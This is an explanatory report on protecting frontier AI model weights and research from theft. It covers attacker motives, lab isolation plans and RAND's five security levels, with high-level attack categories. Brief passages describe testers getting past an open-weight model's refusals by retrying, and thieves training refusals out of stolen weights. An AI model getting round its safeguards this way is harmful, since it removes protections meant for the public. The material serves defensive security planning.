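# How frontier AI labs protect their models and research from theft

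## What can be stolen from an AI lab, who wants it, and why it matters

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop some of the most capable AI models of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other technology companies, they have trade secrets, but theirs include a single file that contains most of what the company's largest investments have bought. Anyone who copies that file and has enough computer chips can run the company's product. Governments, competitors and criminals all have reasons to want the file, and some also want to know how the lab made it.

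### Weights and the other targets

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should come next. Numbers called weights determine its behaviour. During training, thousands of chips run the model over enormous amounts of text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce it, repeating the process for weeks or months. Later training turns the model into a usable assistant and teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The chips load the weights from a file, use them to process the user's input, and return an answer.

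Training a model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three-quarters of a word. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices date from the early 2020s, but the gap between them is what makes weights worth stealing, because a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

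According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights file. A thief who reached the weights could probably also take the code that runs them, and starting the model would then mean loading a file onto enough chips, which takes days. People routinely do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Without the code, reconstructing an unpublished design could take months or far longer.

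Exfiltration is the copying of data out of an organisation without permission. A file of model weights can run to terabytes, and RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender, who has a better chance of noticing or blocking so large a transfer. The defender's disadvantage is that a model in service sits in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, points out that inference spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and that the same file stays in use over millions of requests. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet and all other networks, is hard to combine with selling a model, because customers have to reach it online. It suits a model still under development better.

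Attackers may also want a lab's research insights, which are the methods, code, experimental results and know-how that let someone train a comparable model. Much of this information is small. That is partly why RAND left architecture out of its study, since an architecture can leave over a network unnoticed or "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. The main defence for such knowledge is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only what their work requires.

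Code and data overlap with research insights, but a thief can copy them as files. The code that trains and serves a model saves an imitator a great deal of engineering. Training data varies more in value. RAND notes that labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control over much of it.

The remaining targets are plans and communications, including product schedules, chip orders, internal messages and security arrangements. A rival can learn from them where to invest, and thieves can use them to carry out the next theft. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, says the intruders in the SolarWinds espionage operation, which began in 2019, copied emails, documents and security certificates, along with information on how to spread further through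 the victims' networks.

### The thieves

Criminals want money, through ransom or resale, though the resale market for weights is uncertain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of attackers' motives, Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more, but gives several reasons to doubt it. Banerjee adds that activists might steal a model to publish it on principle.

Competitors want to catch up. They can hire a lab's staff, which is usually legal, or copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers and requires no access to its weights. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Competitors and states are therefore hard to separate in practice.

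An insider is an employee, contractor or partner whose legitimate access could serve a theft, willingly or under pressure. Nevo offered Rodriguez and Harris a calculation about this risk. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure of the loyalty of each of 50 people who can read the full weights. If each person's conduct is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The result isn't a forecast, because the 2% is a guess at how far anyone can vouch for a colleague and not a measured rate of betrayal. But it does explain why security specialists care so much about how many people have access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points but agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

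States are far more capable than other attackers, mostly because they can use every method at once. RAND's list of ways to get at a company through people includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job there. The same government can also hack, and may hold a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Some governments have unusual ways of acquiring these. Nevo said Chinese rules oblige any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Recruiting insiders and hacking also make each other easier. A recruited employee knows which system holds the file, and a hacked mailbox may show which employee has debts or relatives within reach of the security services.

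The scale of state cyber operations is hard to establish from outside, but RAND collected some indications. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations. RAND also warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to mount from scratch, because a state that already has the tools and staff can reuse them against another target at little extra cost.

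States certainly pay attention to frontier models. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, as Martin reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Chen was describing a threat to China, so his remarks are evidence that he sees value in such models, but not that China plans to steal one. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists and officials to rank what the field most needs. The respondents ranked a government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to the labs, a conflict of interest the paper discloses at length.

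### Reasons to guard against theft, and reasons for doubt

One reason theft matters, which applies almost only to weights, is that a thief can use the model without the lab's safeguards. A lab that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, watches for dangerous requests and can ban customers. It also trains the model to refuse such requests. The lab can't monitor a stolen copy, and the thief can remove the refusals with further training. Refusals can also be easy to get around. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models for hacking ability. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by trying a few more times.

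The harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The testing did not establish that the models would give such help, but a thief could run a stolen model without those safeguards. Stolen research insights pose this danger less directly, since whoever has them must still train a model.

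One objection is that a thief still has to pay to run the stolen model. Ord (2025) raised it in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, after labs had begun to get better answers by letting models compute for longer on each question. Suppose training stays at GPT-4's scale while the computing used to run the model grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a cost of $78 million falls to about $5 million in two years. A thief who used the model as heavily as customers use the leading ones would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved.

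Only half of that premise has held. Models do compute for longer on hard questions, but Bengio and colleagues report that developers have kept training larger models and that the extra training still improves them. The comparison also assumes use on a commercial scale, while a hostile user may want only one attack. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. The attempt might fail, and a thief without a lab's efficient data centres would pay more, but a sum of this order would not stop an attacker. Ord's objection is much stronger against a thief who hopes to run an economy or a research programme on the stolen model.

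The more serious objection is that a stolen model becomes outdated as labs release better ones and open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is longer for hacking ability. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months with a newer model.

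So a thief who takes a model already on sale gains roughly three to seven months before an equally capable model is free to download. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that theft might give an attacker "years of advantage". That estimate now looks too high for a released model, even if the thief is a country with no AI industry, because such a country can download Kimi too.

Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the best model inside a lab can be further ahead than the one on sale. The followers' speed may also be partly due to copying. The companies that NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distillation include Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in Barry's comparison. If labs managed to block distillation, the lag would probably grow, and stolen weights would be worth more.

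A few months can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the thief wants. They matter if the thief wants to misuse the model. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before everyone has the same abilities without safeguards. If a malicious group steals a model, defenders lose that time. Nevo gave a similar answer to the objection that stolen models soon become outdated, saying that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it does not help that the company has a better one a few months later.

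The months matter less for commercial advantage, and stolen weights are hard to profit from. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI with a public service built on OpenAI's own model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The lab could also recognise its model, for instance by training it to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. A stolen method has neither drawback, because a competitor can build it into its own next model, where the victim would struggle to prove the theft. Banerjee also thinks that weights alone reveal the architecture but few of the methods behind it, unless the lab trained the model on its own internal documents. Research insights therefore deserve at least as much protection as weights if the worry is a company's lead.

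The last reason theft matters is its effect on the race between rivals, which involves both national and safety arguments. American labs often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) uses this reasoning against them, arguing that if a lab builds an AI system that can do AI research better than people, and a state steals it, the lab loses its lead just when it might have used it to develop AI more slowly and safely. This argument assumes that the lead is real and that the lab would be willing to use it that way, which is far from certain.

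Stolen models become outdated, but an automated researcher can help build its own successor, so a thief who takes one need not be left with an old model. Banerjee makes the same exception, using the example of a hypothetical unreleased model that makes a lab's research five times faster. Computing power then becomes the main constraint, because a research programme needs chips to run many copies of the model at once and to carry out the experiments they propose. This limits the potential thieves to a few states and large companies. Using stolen research insights takes even more resources, because the thief must also pay for training. But a method that halves the cost of training is worth more to a thief the more chips they own.

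## Insiders' accounts of plans to isolate AI researchers

Some of what a lab most wants to protect is knowledge in its researchers' heads, and several people in the field have proposed protecting it by moving the researchers. An isolation plan would move AI researchers, or the systems they use, to a secluded or disconnected place. The usual model is Los Alamos, the closed town in New Mexico where Manhattan Project scientists designed the atomic bomb. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) describe in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* how scientists there lived in government housing, worked in separate groups and could discuss the work only with their closest colleagues.

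People who invoke Los Alamos have different goals. Some want to guard secrets. Others want to protect the scientists from governments that might target them, gather the best researchers into one careful team, or contain an AI system that could do harm if it got out. A desert compound might serve one of these goals well and another badly, so each plan's purpose matters.

### Hassabis's secluded research centre

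The earliest plan came from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sebastian Mallaby describes it in his 2026 biography *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage quoted by *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists together in "a secluded research center" to work only on safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mallaby likens the place to Los Alamos and to the secret space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel whose hero Hassabis identifies with. Mallaby writes that the idea occasionally came up in conversation.

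The main aim was to gather talent. Like many people who worried about AI at the time, Hassabis assumed the technology would be safest if a single project developed it. The passage hardly mentions theft.

The idea depended on the leading researchers joining the same team, but in 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a rival. Mallaby writes that believers in a single project saw this as the Fall. Hassabis felt cheated because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans and, in his view, used them against him. If he was right, the plans got out through invited guests, and a secluded site would have protected them only if it had also excluded those guests.

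Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours over three years and to more than a hundred people in and outside DeepMind, according to The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*. The publisher, Penguin Random House, says they include an estranged co-founder and a rival scientist. These interviews are good evidence that Hassabis talked about such a centre, but it is harder to judge how seriously he meant it. He was looking back after the idea had failed, and because he is now in a race, he has some reason to remember that he once hoped to avoid one.

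### OpenAI's air-gapped papers and its bunker

OpenAI took two precautions that isolated information rather than people. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that around 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, wrote strategy papers on an air-gapped computer. Altman ordered a countersurveillance audit, a search for hidden listening devices. Neither precaution is evidence that anyone was spying on the company. OpenAI's leaders carried out both, unlike the more ambitious plans.

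The best known of those plans came up in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was speaking to a group of new researchers. Slashdot quotes the exchange from an excerpt of Hao's book in The Atlantic. Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental work.

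Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that he wanted the bunker because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and the scientists would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. This suggests that the aim was to protect people, since an optional bunker can't do much to guard secrets when those who stay outside may know as much as those inside.

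Some press coverage blurred Sutskever's reason for the bunker. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan For AGI Apocalypse Revealed* describes a shelter against an end-of-the-world "rapture" that the release of AGI would trigger. Sutskever's own explanation concerned governments, and the word "rapture" comes from a researcher who was present and was describing what Sutskever and others believed about AGI.

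The account of the exchange comes from one unnamed researcher's memory, though Hetzner and Ivanova attribute the remark about the bunker being optional to "people present". Hao's book draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees. NDTV adds that Sutskever brought up the bunker on other occasions, which makes it less likely that the researcher mistook a joke for a serious remark. Neither Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, nor the company answered Fortune's request for comment, but the reporters had sent it outside working hours, so little can be inferred from the lack of a reply. Such testimony can establish what a senior person said and the reason he gave. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company ever considered paying for the idea, since a junior researcher in the audience had no way of knowing.

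### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner put his plan in writing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI based on interviews with more than 100 specialists and insiders, recounts that OpenAI fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that made him appear "seemingly overnight" to most people, according to Fortune (2025).

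The chapter *Lock Down the Labs* argues that American labs were protecting the country's most important secrets about as well as a start-up protects its software. It calls for every researcher to work from a SCIF, a sealed facility where US officials handle highly classified material. Researchers would undergo severe vetting and constant monitoring and would have less freedom to leave. Data centres, including those that run finished models, would have no outside connections and would be as well guarded as military bases. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the security.

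Most of these measures are meant to guard secrets, but Aschenbrenner also mentions containment. He thinks it would be foolish to build and test a possibly dangerous system anywhere but on an air-gapped cluster. He would protect research insights first, because labs were already producing the ones that mattered, while the weights of GPT-4 were of little use to China. He guesses that only a few dozen people need to know each breakthrough in detail, few enough for a lab to monitor closely.

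Aschenbrenner acknowledges the complaint that these measures would slow research, but argues that a 10% slowdown, though harmful to a lab that accepts it alone, would be worth it for the country if every lab did the same. He says America would then keep 90% of its progress as an advantage, whereas under current security it keeps nothing because China steals everything. The claim that China steals everything is surely an exaggeration, but his argument does not need it. Suppose half of American research insights leak today. Labs working at 90% of their present speed would still keep more to themselves than they do now if the new measures brought leaks below about 44%, since 90% of 56% is roughly half. Aschenbrenner offers no measurements to show whether moving researchers into sealed facilities would achieve even this modest reduction.

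He also doubts that companies could do this by themselves. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert estimated that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's guess, given without the reasoning behind it.

Aschenbrenner also writes in the chapter that when he raised security with people at the labs, they would nod, say "of course, we'll all be in a bunker" and smirk. So talk of a bunker like Sutskever's was common enough to be a stock reply, and some of those who repeated it evidently weren't making plans. However, Aschenbrenner may have taken some of his ideas about espionage from Sutskever, whom he thanks in a footnote for recommending a Soviet defector's book about spy training, so he isn't a wholly independent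 source.

OpenAI had dismissed him, so he had a motive to portray its security as poor, but others described it similarly. Harris and Harris quote a researcher who said a running joke at one lab was that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. Such jokes are good evidence of what staff believed, but not of a theft. People at the labs belong to the same small social circle, so a dozen such jokes may all come from one rumour.

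### A Manhattan Project for AI

Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the essay, that the government will eventually take charge. He expects a few hundred core researchers to "move to a secure location" by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, while the companies build an enormous cluster. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He calls this mainly a forecast, though he plainly favours it.

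Others had proposed isolation on this scale before him. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single international laboratory on a physically isolated site, with special hardware to keep its systems off the internet. It suggests Singapore as one suitable location. The laboratory's scientists would work in compartments and accept "lifestyle monitoring". This plan covers nearly all the aims at once, with one team, guarded secrets and a contained AI.

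In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, the news site MeriTalk reported. The commissioners were asking mostly for money rather than for researchers to be isolated. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quotes their request for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Epoch AI lists three things that people usually mean by the phrase, none of which involves isolating researchers: the US government starts the project, it pools the private sector's computing power, and spending reaches a share of the economy comparable to the Manhattan or Apollo programmes.

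The desert setting comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper that argues against the whole approach. It describes the project as a "desert compound" full of chips and top researchers, with China watching by satellite. That description fits Aschenbrenner's version and the one Harris and Harris worked out, but the paper also attributes it to the Commission, which had not asked for a compound.

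### What a remote site stops and what it leaves

Harris and Harris give the clearest security reason for leaving the city. Spies can pick up speech and electronic signals from a distance, and in a busy district they and their equipment blend in with ordinary business. Former special forces and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that the simplest remedy is to build on empty land far from any city.

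Isolation would probably reduce casual leaks as well, because people who live among colleagues have fewer outsiders to talk to. Aschenbrenner writes that a spy need only go to parties in San Francisco to pick up secrets. Harris and Harris say that as independent researchers in 2020 they were already receiving updates on unannounced training runs. But isolated researchers would still have telephones and take holidays. The authorities at Los Alamos closely monitored all communication with the outside world, and without similar monitoring, a move to the desert would make gossip harder but would not stop it.

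A guarded compound in America would give researchers only limited protection from coercion. Guards can keep an agent away from a scientist, which is roughly the danger Sutskever described, but they can't protect the scientist's relatives in China. Harris and Harris, drawing on intelligence professionals, say Chinese services put pressure on researchers through their families, starting with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's medical care or career, and going as far as prison.

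A lab that moved to a remote site but kept its network connections would be about as exposed to hackers as before. Any improvement would come from cutting those connections, which a lab can also do in a city. Even an air gap can be breached. Aschenbrenner's list of what states have already done includes getting into an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme, presumably a reference to Stuxnet, the covert operation against Iran's uranium enrichment. That case is less discouraging than it sounds, because the attackers wanted to get destructive code in, while a thief would also have to get a very large file out.

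Isolating researchers would leave some security weaknesses in place. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that, in his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers unnoticed. He said it went unrepaired for months after security staff and managers had heard of it. This is a single anonymous account, but if it is accurate, the lab needed to fix the flaw more than it needed to isolate its researchers.

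A new site could temporarily increase the danger from suppliers, because it has to be equipped from scratch. Harris and Harris report that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for important components, and that moving that production to the United States would take years. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

Los Alamos itself was vulnerable to recruited insiders. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while he worked there. Moving to a remote place would not improve the odds in Nevo's calculation about insiders, but vetting, monitoring and giving fewer people access would. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be real threats. It began to require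 two authorised people to approve risky tasks and watched its staff for unusual behaviour, neither of which requires a remote site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a project of this kind, lists stolen weights among the crises the project should have a plan for.

The site could not be kept secret either, at least if the computers were there. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project would use too much power to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers would still be a threat. Harris and Harris point out that an attack on the site could also help thieves by driving the work into less secure buildings.

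A few hundred researchers would be much easier to hide if they worked away from the data centre. But they would then need a long-distance connection to their computers, and intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that even dedicated cables between distant campuses would be too vulnerable.

A remote site is most useful for preventing eavesdropping or protecting the scientists, and less useful for preventing theft of the weights. Containing an AI system depends on whether the computers are disconnected, and where the researchers live hardly matters. Forming a single careful team is more a political problem than a geographic one, because its members have to agree to join.

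### Why the plans stalled

Nobody in these accounts names a site that anyone chose, paid for or built. Aschenbrenner wrote of "whatever secure facility they find". In February 2025, Axios (2025) described the project as something the Commission still wanted lawmakers to set up, and two months later Harris and Harris were urging the government to be ready to break ground. According to Epoch AI, US energy officials have repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but those comparisons aren't evidence that a facility exists. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that they have been more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have gone against the security response he expected. A small secret facility could exist without any of these people knowing about it.

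Rivalry is the best-supported explanation. It ended Hassabis's hope for a single team, and it explains why no lab would want to accept a slowdown on its own. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris, in what he called a guess, that the company's leaders knew they would never lose their jobs over bad security but could lose their chance at glory by falling behind. Mallaby leans towards seeing the race as inevitable. The reviewer on LessWrong disagrees, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation.

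Corporate ownership explains less about why the plans stalled. Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and Hassabis accepted mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, which any research centre would have needed. He clashed with Google's chief executive around 2017, but the review does not connect this with the secluded centre. OpenAI had no parent company, yet Sutskever's bunker got no further than the secluded centre did.

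Commercial products better explain one part of the plans. Mallaby writes that caution collapsed after ChatGPT, when the "incentives for gradualism crumbled". A model on sale has to stay online, and Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. But a company can sell a model and still isolate the people who are developing the next one.

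Recruitment might be an obstacle to isolating researchers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a start-up. Harris and Harris accept that some would refuse, but suspect that many of the best would come because they see the work as a calling and would hate to miss it. No lab has tested either prediction. Vetting could rule out more people than the remote location would deter. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass a government background check.

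Nevo disputes the assumption behind all of this, that large numbers of people would have to move. He told Tschirhart and Stockton that even the strictest level of protection RAND describes would isolate only small groups working directly on the most advanced models, because most of a lab's staff never need to read the full weights. Research insights are harder to protect this way because more people need them. But Aschenbrenner himself points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. If a lab could match those firms by vetting its staff, dividing up knowledge and monitoring its networks, the remaining reason to move researchers to a desert would be the threat from the most determined states.

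It may also be too early to call the plans failures. Sutskever wanted a bunker built before AGI was released, and Aschenbrenner puts the move between late 2026 and 2028.

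## Threat models and the five security levels for model weights

A lab has to decide whom it wants to keep out before it can sensibly choose between defences such as stricter passwords and a sealed building. A threat model describes the attackers a defence has to stop and what they can do. Several later designs for protecting AI start from the threat model in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), the RAND study already quoted on training costs and insiders. The study uses two matching scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, ranks attackers by their resources, and security level, from SL1 to SL5, ranks a lab's protection by which of those attackers it should stop.

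### How RAND made the scales

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four others had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, commercial reports, government documents and press coverage, largely to check whether each kind of attack had ever succeeded.

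The researchers listed an attack if they found a case of it succeeding. They also included a few attacks with no public case, either because several experts testified that the attack had happened in secret or because most of those who commented thought a new technique was likely to work. Experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The researchers showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other.

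A defence against a given attack belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers score above the minimum for that attack. For instance, all attackers below OC4 get the minimum score for picking up a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, so protection against this first appears at SL4. Further rounds of comment shaped the final lists, because defences interact and a lab needs spare ones in case some fail.

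### The five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues define each class by the people, time and money that go into a single operation, plus whatever the attacker already has.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Existing advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
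| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
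| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND groups insiders with syndicates in OC3, although a resentful engineer doesn't have the ten people or million-dollar budget associated with that category. It does so because stopping either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

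OC4 and OC5 operations differ in priority as much as in the attacker's nationality. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a lab faces OC5 therefore depends on how much such a state wants its model, which the lab may have no way to find out.

### Nine categories of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Most of its precedents come from outside the AI industry. They are good evidence that a kind of attack can work, but little evidence of how often it does.

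Four categories cover fairly ordinary hacking. Attackers can run unauthorised code on a company's machines, as the WannaCry ransomware did on 200,000 computers in 150 countries. They can take over legitimate credentials, as when hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn. They can also undermine the access control system itself, which is harder. The CIA and German intelligence did a version of this for decades by secretly owning Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakening its products. Finally, attackers can bypass the main security system by finding an unguarded copy. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept data on 17.5 million people.

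A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation and attempts to work out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access.

RAND's next category, "nontrivial access to data or networks", covers eavesdropping, stray signals and methods of crossing air gaps. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. Physical access is a separate category, ranging from unlocked doors to military takeover. Attackers posing as night janitors, for example, installed keystroke recorders at the bank Sumitomo Mitsui in London.

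Supply chain attacks go through a company's suppliers. Thieves reached the financial information of 110 million Target customers through the retailer's heating and ventilation contractor. The ninth category is human intelligence, which means getting information or access through people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

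Spending more on one category doesn't make up for neglecting another. A company with perfect software can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

### How to read the feasibility table

Each attack gets a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores that Nevo and colleagues give for human intelligence:

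| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the company, for example as an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the company's own leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Amateurs and lone professionals have little chance with any of these. At OC3, the chance of a successful bribe or threat jumps to 60–80%, but the chance of placing a candidate stays at the minimum because the attacker would have to train people long before they apply. An ordinary intelligence operation has roughly even odds of getting its candidate hired. A top-priority one will probably succeed at everything in the table, so a lab has strong reason to assume that a state can recruit someone inside it.

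The percentages assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, unless the attack targets a particular defence, in which case they assume that defence is in place. Success means a useful step towards the weights, not necessarily the theft itself. If a theft requires three such steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, it succeeds about a third of the time.

Some attacks are within reach only of states, and these make the higher levels necessary. Besides placing candidates and using leverage, they include breaking into tamper-resistant hardware and armed break-ins. RAND puts the number of such attacks at eight in the body of the study and "about a dozen" in the summary, but the table shows nine that score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5.

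### What each level adds

Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes dozens, and the table gives the main ones.

| Level | Goal | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
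| SL3 | Likely to stop syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, two-party authorisation, an insider threat programme, elite outside teams attempting break-ins |
| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading states | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, special-purpose chips at outside connections, vetting of investors |
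| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or tamper-proof storage hardware, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable or in-house suppliers |

RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

SL2 is mostly good security practice applied without gaps, and RAND's experts largely agreed on its contents. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 does cover them, and its main idea is to let people use the weights without being able to read the file. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who retrain the model work through a similarly narrow interface, or run any code they like in an environment that lets very little data out. RAND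 would let 100 people run code in that environment, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 make copies.

Two-party authorisation requires a second person's approval before anyone can reach a sensitive asset. Nevo calculates that cutting the number of trusted people from 50 to 20 raises the chance that all of them stay loyal from 36% to 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of at least one traitor. Two-party authorisation lowers the risk to about 6% if a theft then needs two traitors. A state that sets out to recruit two people will have a higher chance of success than that.

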